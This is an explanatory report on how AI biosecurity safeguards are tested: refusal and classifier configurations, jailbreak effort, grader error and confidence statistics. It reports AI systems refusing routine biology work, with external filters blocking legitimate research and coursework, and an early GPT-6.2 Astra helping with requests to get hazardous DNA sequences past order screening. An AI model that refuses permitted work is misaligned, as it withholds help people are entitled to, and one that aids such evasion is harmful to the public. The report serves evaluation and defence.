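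Testing only the complete system causes the opposite problem. A classifier that reads incoming requests can block one before the model sees it. If it blocks every request in a test, the developer doesn't learn whether the model would have refused. The system would score 100% even if the model's own refusals had stopped working.

A thorough assessment therefore needs at least four configurations:

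| Trained refusals | Classifiers | Whose situation this resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Someone who has stolen the weights and retrained the model |
| On | Off | A vetted user, or an attacker who has fooled the classifiers |
| Off | On | An attacker who has talked the model out of refusing |
| On | On | An ordinary member of the public |

Account monitoring doesn't fit easily into this table. It works over days or weeks, so a test that sends a batch of questions in one afternoon barely measures it. To test it, the developer would have to let red-teamers behave like real customers for some time and count how many lost their accounts before learning anything useful.

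Outsiders can't run most of these configurations without the developer's help. LatchBio, a biology software company that tests how AI models respond to research tasks, describes this as a limit of its own benchmark in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*. It could not separate the performance of a developer's classifiers from that of the developer's other system-level protections.

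One layer of safeguards can block far fewer high-risk prompts than the full set. SecureBio found that with OpenAI's external filters off, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best systems with several layers refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts. A system could meet a 90% requirement even if its model refused only 66% on its own, unless the developer also set a minimum for each layer.

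### GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals

In a separate assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio found a problem when it asked the model for help getting hazardous sequences past the checks on DNA orders. Earlier pre-release models from OpenAI had refused every such request even with the classifiers off, so SecureBio had good reason to expect Astra to refuse too.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
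| 26 October | SecureBio receives access to the model |
| 30 October | It sends OpenAI its preliminary findings, including a refusal rate of 2.1% with the biological classifiers off |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions, close to those it plans to launch |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report, in which the updated version refuses 100% with the classifiers off |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
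| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary |

All three configurations with production safeguards also refused 100% of the requests, through system-level blocks. If SecureBio had tested only those, it would have recorded a perfect score both before and after the repair.

The 2.1% figure slightly overstates how helpful the early version was, because in some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then continued the task. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk but warns that the help might still work for a harmful sequence. A grader who records only whether the model refused would count this as full cooperation, while one who looks only for dangerous sequences in the answer might call it safe. Neither label is quite right, so a company that writes a refusal rate into its release criteria has to decide beforehand how to count such cases.

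SecureBio thinks the fault mattered even if no ordinary user could have reached it, because an attacker might jailbreak the classifiers and a developer might turn them off for trusted users. In either case, the model's own refusals are the main safeguard left. According to its system card, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI limits approved customers to the approved subject and use, continues to monitor them, and still restricts the most dangerous help. But with the classifiers off, those restrictions would depend mostly on the model itself.

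OpenAI found a related weakness in its own tests. Both GPT-6.2 models were initially worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules, and the company adjusted the point at which they refuse, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The same flaw in the model's training may have caused both problems, although OpenAI's finding covered high-risk requests in general.

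The repair took a week at most, which is encouraging but also a reason for some caution. OpenAI knew which benchmark had exposed the fault, and SecureBio ran the same benchmark on the repaired version. A score of 100% could mean that OpenAI had restored the model's general reluctance to help with dangerous biology, or that it had taught the model to refuse this kind of request and little else. Evaluators could tell these apart by keeping some requests on related subjects hidden from the developer and using them only after the repair. As further checks, SecureBio also ran its refusal benchmark BioTIER and had virologists put high-risk questions to the pre-release versions.

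SecureBio's independence makes the finding more credible. It kept control of its methods, though OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model. Under its published principles, SecureBio may not accept funding that depends on the results and must say publicly if a developer gives it too little access, though in some projects it charges the developer to cover its costs. OpenAI still set the timetable, and the final report came only four days before the launch, which would have left little time to fix a second fault without a delay.

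Refusal behaviour can also change after a release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that, over the roughly three months in which the work was being finished, Google introduced blocks outside the model and Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous questions rose by almost 30%. A developer could just as quietly make a change that lowers refusals. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that they still fail. Every refusal rate needs a date and a description of the exact configuration, or nobody can say later whether it still applies.

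### Ways to measure a safeguard's strength

A refusal rate is the easiest measure to obtain, but it depends heavily on how obvious the purpose of the requests is, and a real attacker can choose how much to disclose. LatchBio's benchmark, BiosecBench-Refusal, has 46 "red-team" tasks that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, refusal rates on these tasks ranged from 1% to 62%. The production versions of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 100% of requests on SecureBio's benchmark, where the purpose is plain. The tests covered different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a criterion such as "refuses at least 95% of harmful requests" would mean little without a description of the requests.

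To measure a classifier's miss rate, the developer collects messages that experts have labelled as harmful, runs the classifier on them and counts how many it lets through. This tests one layer of the safeguards in isolation, which is useful for finding out what a new filter adds. Most classifiers give each message a score and block those above a chosen threshold, so the developer can reduce misses by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. A miss rate is therefore incomplete without a false alarm rate, as a refusal rate is without a figure for harmless questions.

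It's much harder to measure misses in real traffic, because nobody has labelled it. Suppose a classifier lets through a billion messages, 10 of them harmful. A reviewer who reads 10,000 of these messages at random has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a harmful one. This is a good reason to run a second, stronger classifier offline, as Anthropic does. But the second classifier will also miss some harmful messages, and they may be the same ones if both classifiers learned from similar examples.

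Testers measure the effort an attack takes in expert hours, the time skilled people need to find a universal jailbreak, which is a technique that works on a wide range of forbidden questions. A universal jailbreak matters more than a single leaked answer because someone trying to make a weapon would have many questions, including follow-up questions after each failure. Hours are also easier than a percentage to compare with the time an attacker has. A filter that takes 500 expert hours to break will stop a novice who gives up after a weekend, but not a team that can spend six months.

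A short time to a bypass doesn't always mean a safeguard is weak. Researchers at Cisco got past the protections of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns, according to Digital Trends, which cites a Wall Street Journal investigation. That is alarming if anyone could have done it, but the number of turns doesn't show how many hours the researchers had spent learning to write the attack. They obtained "potentially dangerous" answers, and a test of uplift would have to establish how much those answers would help a novice. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the Journal that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. If she is right, developers should ask how much persistence an attack takes.

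Expert hours are a limited measure because once somebody publishes or sells a bypass, the next attacker needs no expertise. Protection then depends on how quickly the company notices and repairs it. If someone finds a new universal jailbreak every 30 days and the company takes three days to discover and repair each one, the safeguards are open 10% of the time to anyone who has the current bypass. Doubling the interval between discoveries or halving the response time would cut that to 5%. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Its February 2026 risk report includes a section of evidence on how available the most effective ones are and how the company deals with them, both of which Anthropic treats as part of the risk from known weapons.

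A bounty offers money to anyone who reports a bypass. Anthropic, for example, offers "substantial rewards" for universal jailbreaks. A successful claim proves that a weakness exists and usually shows the company how to fix it. An unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence that the safeguards hold. If the reward is $25,000 and an expert who values an hour's work at $200 expects a 10% chance of winning, the expected prize is $2,500, so the expert should give up after about 12 hours. If nobody claims the reward, the developer has learned only that a bypass probably takes more than about 12 hours' work, and an attacker willing to spend months might still find one. The result would be more informative if the company published how many people tried and for how long.

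Government testers can bring expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modelling that bounty hunters usually lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes continuing tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. It credits them with this expertise, which should help testers concentrate on the questions a real attacker would ask.

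None of these measures can replace the others. A determined expert might get past a filter in an hour even if it misses very few ordinary harmful requests, and a filter that takes experts weeks to defeat might still miss clumsy requests of a type its developers didn't anticipate.

### The price of false alarms

Developers could make any of these numbers look better by blocking more requests. They hold back because harmful requests are extremely rare, so even a very accurate filter blocks mostly harmless ones.

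Suppose a company receives a billion requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 990 | 10 |
| Legitimate requests | About 1 million | About 999 million |

Only about one blocked request in a thousand is harmful. A stricter filter that caught 99.9% of harmful requests but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would stop nine more harmful requests and block nine million more legitimate ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the nine requests could lead to. It obviously isn't if they are for a recipe that any library holds, but it could well be if they are for the missing step in making a pandemic virus.

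A second check on the flagged requests can improve this trade-off. If it correctly clears 99% of the false alarms and mistakenly clears 5% of the harmful requests, the company blocks about 10,000 legitimate requests, a hundredth as many as before, and misses about 60 harmful ones, 50 more than before. Account monitoring could catch some of those 50 later if the system still records what the second check cleared.

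A biological filter that wrongly blocks a million requests in a billion has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but most of those false alarms fall on people asking about biology. If 1% of all requests concern biology and all the false alarms fall on them, the filter wrongly blocks one biology question in ten. A company could therefore accurately report a false-alarm rate of 0.1% across all its customers even though the filter frequently interrupts biologists.

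Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak, according to Digital Trends. Wrongly blocking a question in an outbreak could lead to deaths, so the harm from blocking should be weighed against the harm from answering. Digital Trends also reports that OpenAI's leaders have resisted refusing biology questions on a large scale, since people in public health and drug discovery use the company's models. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complains that when Anthropic launched Fable 5, its safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. This is one critic's account in an openly hostile essay, but it is consistent with Leong's report that Fable 5 rejects dual-use biology queries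 entirely.

LatchBio's benchmark gives the complaints some numerical support. Alongside its disguised hazards, it includes 61 routine tasks adapted from published research, and refusal rates on these ranged from 7% to 74%. Many of the combinations refused routine tasks at least as often as they refused the concealed hazards. In one exercise, an agent running on GPT-5.5 only had to judge whether each task was acceptable, yet the system refused 60% of the routine tasks. LatchBio found that two-thirds of those refusals came from OpenAI's external filter, which blocked the requests because they mentioned the biology, before the model could give an opinion.

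SecureBio is more optimistic, calling the conflict between refusing too much and too little "real but bounded". Gemini 3.1 Pro's results support this view, since it refused more hazardous questions without answering fewer harmless ones. In LatchBio's tests, however, systems that refused more of the disguised hazards also refused more routine work, with a correlation of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1.

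The questions probably explain the difference. *BioTIER* (Marshall, 2026) aims to isolate the "tiny fraction of information" that could contribute to a catastrophe, and a filter can learn to recognise a small, well-defined set of subjects. LatchBio deliberately made its dangerous tasks look like normal research, so any filter that reacts to how a task looks will treat dangerous and normal tasks alike. If this is right, developers can reduce false alarms a good deal by defining the forbidden subjects more precisely, but they will still have trouble with an attacker whose requests look like a scientist's. Vetted access is the obvious remedy for the scientists, but it means relying more on the trained refusals that failed in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

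### Traffic the filter never saw

All the figures so far assume that the filter is running. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report disclosing that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and give feedback for training. The gap lasted eleven months, from the classifiers' introduction in May 2025 until April 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to those platforms, which produced around 133 million exchanges.

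The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged messages never reached a reviewer. Anyone monitoring for alarms would have seen none and might have concluded that the contractors were behaving well.

The contractors were also screened less carefully than "vetted access" implies. Outside vendors chose them, and Anthropic says many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in its CB-1 threshold, people with a basic technical background. The company concedes that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model.

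Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent through the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from red-teaming. The company examined the remaining 62 by hand and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help.

This is reassuring only to the extent that Sonnet 5 can spot a harmful conversation. Anthropic could check this with the red-teaming transcripts, since it should have its own record of which sessions involved dangerous biology. If Sonnet 5 flagged 95% of those sessions, it probably missed few open attempts by others. If it flagged half, there might have been twice as many harmful conversations as the 62 transcripts indicate. Either way, a contractor hiding their purpose would be harder to spot than a red-teamer following instructions.

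A classifier's measured miss rate applies only to the messages it reads. The share of harmful requests that a company stops is at most the share that reaches the classifier multiplied by the share that the classifier catches. If the classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests it reads, but 2% of harmful requests bypass it through a gap in coverage, the company stops 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97%, and its true miss rate is about 3% instead of 1%. This calculation assumes that attackers don't know about the gap. Those who do will send all their requests through it, and for them the miss rate is 100%.

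Anthropic lowered the safety verdict it had given itself in February for known chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade." The earlier verdict had rested partly on the company's belief that its safeguards were running everywhere. Red-teaming the public version of Claude would not have corrected that belief, because the public version was working properly.

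Finding such a gap requires a different kind of test. A company can list every route by which a person or program can reach the model, including those used by contractors, cloud partners and its own staff, and send a harmless test message that the classifier should recognise through each one. It then checks that each message was blocked and logged. It can also compare the number of messages the model answered with the number the classifier read, which should match. In the contractors' case, the two numbers would have differed by about 133 million. Anthropic has since begun work on a related weakness. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than the company intended.

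## Reading a single success or failure rate

Suppose a news report says that a new model "gave dangerous help in 2% of tests". Either of these invented tests could have produced that figure.

| What a reader needs to know | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Which requests | 100 blunt questions about dangerous pathogens | 100 disguised questions about the steps attackers find hardest |
| Which attackers | A script that pastes in the questions | Biologists with experience of jailbreaking |
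| How many tries | One per question | Up to 50 per question |
| Which safeguards | Trained refusals only | Refusals, classifiers and account bans |
| Who graded the answers | Another AI model | Two virologists |
| What counted as dangerous | Any relevant fact | Help that would get a novice past a difficult step |

A rate of 2% in Test A would be a poor result for the model's refusals, because nobody tried to get around them. It might still mean little risk to the public, since the leaked facts could be trivial and the classifiers might have caught them. In Test B, 2% would be a very good result, because experts tried up to 5,000 times and got useful answers to only two questions. The safeguards in use can matter as much as the number. For instance, SecureBio's refusal rate of 2.1% for an early GPT-6.2 Astra applied only with the biological classifiers off.

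### What 100 trials can show

Chance affects the result even when a reader knows all of this. If two of 100 independent trials fail, the true failure rate could be higher or lower than 2%. The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, 95% confidence interval shows this uncertainty by leaving out true rates that would make the observed result surprising. If the true rate were 7%, two or fewer failures would occur only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.24%, two or more failures would be equally unusual. The interval therefore runs from about 0.2% to 7%. The test does not show that the true rate is below 1 in 20, the limit that xAI dropped in June 2026, even though the observed rate is less than half of that.

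A common shortcut, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), assumes that sampling error follows a bell curve. For two failures in 100, it gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end would wrongly suggest that the system had met the 1-in-20 limit. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such intervals are unreliable on small tests and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from about 0.6% to 7%. The shortcut is least reliable after a test with no failures, when it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would rule out any chance of failure.

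If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of no failures in *n* trials would be 0.95 to the power *n*. That chance first drops below 5% at 59 trials, so 59 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. For small rates, the number of failure-free trials needed for the same confidence is about three divided by the rate.

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
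|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A team of biologists can't write 30,000 different requests, though a script can send that many in a day. Expert red-teaming will therefore rarely show that a failure rate is very low, however good the experts are.

Each failure raises the number of trials needed. To show a rate below 1 in 20, a tester needs 93 trials if one fails and 124 if two fail. A small test also often fails good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 2% is well below the limit, but it has only a 30% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. It would have a 70% chance of passing a test with 181 trials that allows up to four failures, which gives the same assurance. A developer that trusts its safeguards should therefore prefer the larger test. It also has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because a tester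 who keeps adding trials until the result looks good will pass some systems that should fail.

A test with no failures also can't establish that a system ever fails. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower end of the exact confidence interval is always zero in this case. In that paper's experiment, a model gave no harmful outputs at one temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, and four at another. A developer that tested only one setting could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

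### Trials that repeat one another

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester writes ten questions and rewords each one ten times to get 100 requests. If the model always treats the rewordings of a question alike, the tester has run only ten independent trials. Zero failures would then rule out only failure rates above 26%, whereas zero failures in 100 independent trials would rule out rates above 3%.

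Real rewordings of a request are somewhere between identical and independent. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to trick the models being tested. The chance of a harmful answer often differed by several orders of magnitude between wordings of the same request. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance with the worst rewording.

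Rewordings are therefore worth testing, but a tester shouldn't count each one as a full extra trial. The simplest solution is to calculate the interval from the number of distinct questions and record a question as a failure if any of its wordings gets through. The result then has a slightly different meaning, because it measures how many topics an attacker could get help with after trying ten wordings of each.

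### What happens when an attacker asks again

The 2% in the headline may come from asking each question once, but an attacker who gets a refusal can ask again. How much that helps depends on how the 2% is spread across the requests. The table gives the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer under three assumptions, each with an average failure rate of 2% on a single try.

| Tries per request | Every request has a 2% chance each time | Most requests have almost no chance, a few have a high one | 2 requests in 100 always succeed, the rest never do |
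|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 32% | 2% |

A 2% success rate can mean that every request has a 2% chance of succeeding on each try, in which case an attacker who keeps retrying can get an answer to almost anything. It can also mean that two requests in a hundred always succeed and the rest never do. Retrying then doesn't help the attacker, and the danger depends entirely on what those two requests are about. A company can deal with repeated attempts by limiting retries or banning accounts, but those measures do nothing about a request that works the first time.

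A test that sends each request once can't distinguish these cases, because all three give 2% in the first row. The tester has to send at least some requests several times. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes a method that needs only a few tries per request. The tester fits a curve called a beta distribution to how the chance of success varies between requests, then uses it to estimate how many requests would succeed within a much larger number of tries. The middle column of the table uses such a curve, with parameters of 0.1 and 4.9. The estimate depends on the curve being right for requests that never succeeded during the test, which are the ones the test provides the least information about.

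Angell and colleagues measured the effect directly on five small open-weight models, using 313 harmful requests and no jailbreaks. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Phi-4 went from 1.0% to 27.1%. These models are much weaker than frontier models and ran without classifiers, so their percentages are weak evidence about commercial products. But the results show that models with nearly the same rate on one try can have very different rates after many.

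Real requests vary widely in their chance of getting a harmful answer. About a quarter of the requests to Llama never got one in 10,000 tries, whereas practically all of them would have succeeded within 1,000 if each had had a 1.6% chance on every try.

### Why high scores on each step may not add up

Retries can make a safeguard weaker than its failure rate suggests. A model's success rate on individual steps can overstate its capability on long tasks, since one wrong step can ruin a plan. A model that gets each of ten necessary steps right 80% of the time gets the whole plan right only 11% of the time.

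This calculation assumes that nobody corrects the mistakes. Suppose the user notices half of the errors and retries each of those steps once, with the same 80% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 88% of the time and the whole plan 28% of the time. A user who notices every error gets each step right 96% of the time and the whole plan 66% of the time. An expert, who recognises more of the mistakes, would get closer to 66% than a novice.

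The steps may not be independent either. If the model gets every step right in 80% of plans and every step wrong in the other 20%, it will score 80% on each step and 80% of its plans will work. With ten independent steps, the same score would mean that only 11% of plans work. Only a test of the whole task can show which figure is closer.

An attacker may also need several harmful answers, which makes an imperfect safeguard less useful to them. Suppose a project requires ten separate answers and each request has an independent 2% chance of getting through. With 50 tries at each answer, the attacker has about a 1% chance of obtaining all ten. With 200 tries at each, the chance is 84%, but the attacker may have to send as many as 2,000 forbidden requests, and a company that monitors its accounts should notice well before then. A 2% failure rate is much less worrying if the company bans people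 after a few dozen attempts.

### Mistakes by the grader

Somebody has to decide which answers were harmful. In large tests this is usually another AI model, and its mistakes can be more common than the failures it is looking for. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect:

**expected reported rate = true rate × share of harmful answers the grader catches + (1 − true rate) × share of safe answers it wrongly flags**

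If 2% of a model's answers are harmful, a hypothetical grader that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones will produce a reported failure rate of 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.7%. Nearly three-quarters of the reported failures are false alarms, even though the grader classifies about 95% of answers correctly.

*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models safer, compares an automated grader's decisions with those of people who labelled 500 answers without seeing them. The two agreed on 90.8% of the answers, but the grader flagged 43 of the 314 that people considered safe and missed three of the 186 that they considered unsafe. If it made errors at the same rates on a system with a true failure rate of 2%, the measured failure rate would be about 15%, and for a system that never failed it would be almost 14%.

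The paper therefore treats its reported attack success rates as upper bounds. That is a reasonable way to avoid underestimating danger, but a developer couldn't use this grader to apply a limit of 1 in 20, because every system would fail.

A developer that knows its grader's error rates can estimate the true failure rate from the reported one. With the invented grader, it would subtract the 5% false-alarm rate from 6.7% and divide the result by 0.85, the difference between 90% and 5%, to recover the true 2%. When failures are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change this estimate a lot. If the grader's false-alarm rate were 6% instead of 5%, the same reported figure would imply a true rate of 0.8%. It would be safer for experts to read every flagged answer, which takes little time when there are few, and a sample of the answers the grader passed.

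Automated graders also do worse on the strange answers that jailbreaks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label more than 6,000 answers from attacks on four open-weight models, all of which one automated grader had flagged as harmful. Four other graders performed only slightly better than chance. Agreement among the graders was not a reliable sign that they were right, so a majority vote would not have solved the problem. The paper's counts imply that people considered only about a fifth of the flagged answers harmful, although the percentages printed beside those counts are reversed.

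This comparison understates how accurate the graders would be on a typical test, because the researchers labelled only flagged answers. They left out the plain refusals, which make up most of such a test and which any grader should recognise. Still, an attack success rate counts only flagged answers, so errors among them directly affect the published number.

Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. If a grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, a request that gets only safe answers still has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 tries. Angell and colleagues also used an automated grader, so some of the increase they found after 10,000 samples may be grader error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests collecting several flagged answers to a request before concluding that the attack worked.

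Even with perfect grading, the rate of harmful answers depends on how harm is defined. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labellers, who scored answers on a five-point scale and counted anything from partial compliance upwards as harmful. They judged whether the model was willing to help, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count. This definition suits tests of refusals, but it overstates how much help an attacker gets. If only one in four willing answers is correct and useful, a 2% rate of willing answers means a 0.5% rate of useful ones. An expert who graded only for usefulness, however, could overlook a model that was willing to help but happened to be wrong this time. A developer could avoid both problems by reporting the two rates separately.

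### Comparing one attack success rate with another

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing one model's rate, such as the 2% here, with another's makes sense only if both rates estimate the same kind of quantity and both tests measure it accurately. They found that published studies often fail to meet one or both conditions.

One study reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreaking method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older method. The study generated one answer per request for the older method, but generated 392 for the new one and picked the most promising. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the extra tries could account for much of the difference.

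Chouldechova and colleagues also took the requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods and put each one to a Llama 2 model 50 times without any jailbreak. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best method in the original comparison had scored 88%, with a slightly different grader. Repeated attempts may therefore explain much of the success credited to the jailbreaks.

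The choice of requests can be just as misleading. The same comparison used 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one that asked how the paid subscription model of adult websites works. The models answered between 31% and 52% of the requests without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues judge that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A model that answered the other nine would score badly on safety for mostly acceptable behaviour. Biology tests can have the same problem if they include questions that any textbook answers.

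Using the same grader for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true failure rate of 50%, and a grader that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The grader wrongly flags more safe answers from one system and misses more harmful answers from the other, so the reported rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite a real case in which graders often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, an error they rarely made with other models.

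Attack success rates can depend heavily on the test set-up, even when one laboratory tests the same models. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports results for 15 proprietary models. Success rates ranged from 2% to 65% when the attacker had only one prompt, and from 8% to 88% when the attacker could adapt over several turns of conversation. The models' ranking also differed between the two tests. The rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18% with one prompt to 73% over several turns, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell from 64% to 29%. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate from 88% to 43%.

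None of these percentages can be compared with another evaluator's biology results. Conley and Chang deliberately chose difficult prompts on subjects that included hate speech and profanity, and they tested the models without the content filters of a finished product. They warn against reading the rates as estimates of real-world failure rates. Yet the headline of *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) adds, directly after that claim, that attack success rates "hit 88%". This appears to be the multi-turn rate for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, across many kinds of harm and not only bioweapons. Cisco's tests of individual subjects were also small, with five attacks per model in most cases. If all five attacks fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%.

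### From the test set to real use

The success rate of malicious requests after release can differ widely from the rate on a test set, because it depends on how attackers phrase their requests. Suppose that a model refuses all 90 blunt requests in a test set, but two of the ten disguised ones get through. The overall success rate is 2%, but the rate for disguised requests is 20%. If 80% of real attackers' requests are disguised, 16% of their requests will succeed. If only 1% are disguised, 0.2% will. The developer usually doesn't know how real attackers will phrase their requests.

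In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) treat a failure probability as a property of a model together with a particular distribution of prompts. Their estimates varied substantially when they changed the prompts. They studied excessively long and repetitive answers, which are much easier to measure than biological harm. They describe their probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how common a failure will be after release.

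A developer can make a test more like real use by choosing prompts that resemble its customers' conversations. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI does this in its deployment simulation, but that the method loses precision when failures are rare enough. These rare failures may matter most. If attackers send a million harmful requests and one in a million gets through, they will get one harmful answer on average, but a test of 30,000 requests would probably find no failures.

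One way around this is to measure how close each request came to succeeding. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, estimate the chance that each test request would produce a harmful output, even if it never actually did. They then look at how the highest of these chances grows with the number of requests. Their method assumes that it follows a regular pattern:

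**−log(highest chance among *n* requests) = C × *n*^(−k)**

The constants C and k come from the ten most dangerous requests in the test. For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, or 10 to the power of −6, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 10 to the power of −4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. The developer would therefore expect harmful answers at larger scales, even though its test of 1,000 requests had probably produced none.

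Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous substances, nine of them biological. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and the method underestimated the danger about a third of the time. That is good for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a tenfold error is as large as the gap between a limit of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 100. In most of the experiments, they measured the chance that the model would produce one specific sentence or keyword, which is easy to calculate but only a rough stand-in for useful help.

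Angell and colleagues use fewer samples to estimate the small chances that such a forecast needs. They alter the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect its answers, and correct for the alteration. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples they could estimate a chance of around 1 in 10,000 for a given request, whereas someone sampling the original model would need about 10,000 tries to expect one harmful answer. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a developer could use it but most outside evaluators couldn't. It also relies on an automated grader.

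Both methods assume that requests after release will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries, unlike their simulated ones, may adapt their requests to the model. If attackers learn from each refusal, a forecast that treats their requests as random draws from a fixed set could be far too low.

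## Combining several tests into one judgement

A developer close to a release may have a dozen test results that support different conclusions. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, improved on virology but got worse at everyday laboratory methods, which SecureBio described as "mixed changes relative to earlier models". The developer must still decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Two developers could reach opposite answers from the same scores by combining them differently.

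### Four ways to combine results

One method is to add safeguards as soon as any single test raises an alarm. Google's alert thresholds are similar, but a model that reaches one gets a closer assessment before safeguards are added.

Another rule is to require the model to pass every test before the developer concludes that it lacks the ability. This gives the same answer as the any-alarm rule unless a result is missing or ambiguous. If one of eight tests breaks and the other seven are clean, a developer using the any-alarm rule carries on, but a developer that needs eight passes has to add the safeguards.

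Anthropic worked this way in 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 about ten kinds of test, from trials of help with acquiring weapons to short computational biology tasks. The company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help its ASL-3 safeguards were meant to prevent, so it released the model with those safeguards. The system card for the next version, Opus 4.1, still had a section of "rule-out evaluations" for the tier above ASL-3. OpenAI reasoned similarly about ChatGPT agent, as did Meta about Muse Wonder.

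A developer can also ask specialists to reach an overall judgement from all the evidence. Anthropic moved towards this in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy to put less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2*, the summary of Mythos Preview's system card. xAI's current framework also ends in an overall judgement. OpenAI leaves some room for one by calling its cutoffs indicative.

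The remaining method is a structured safety argument, or safety case. The developer starts with a claim, such as "this model does not raise the risk of an epidemic above our limit", breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Google requires a written safety argument before it releases a model that has reached its threshold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds: inability cases, in which the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous capability, and control cases, in which the developer argues that safeguards will stop people from misusing it. Safety cases contain a lot of expert judgement, but a reader can see which claim each judgement supports.

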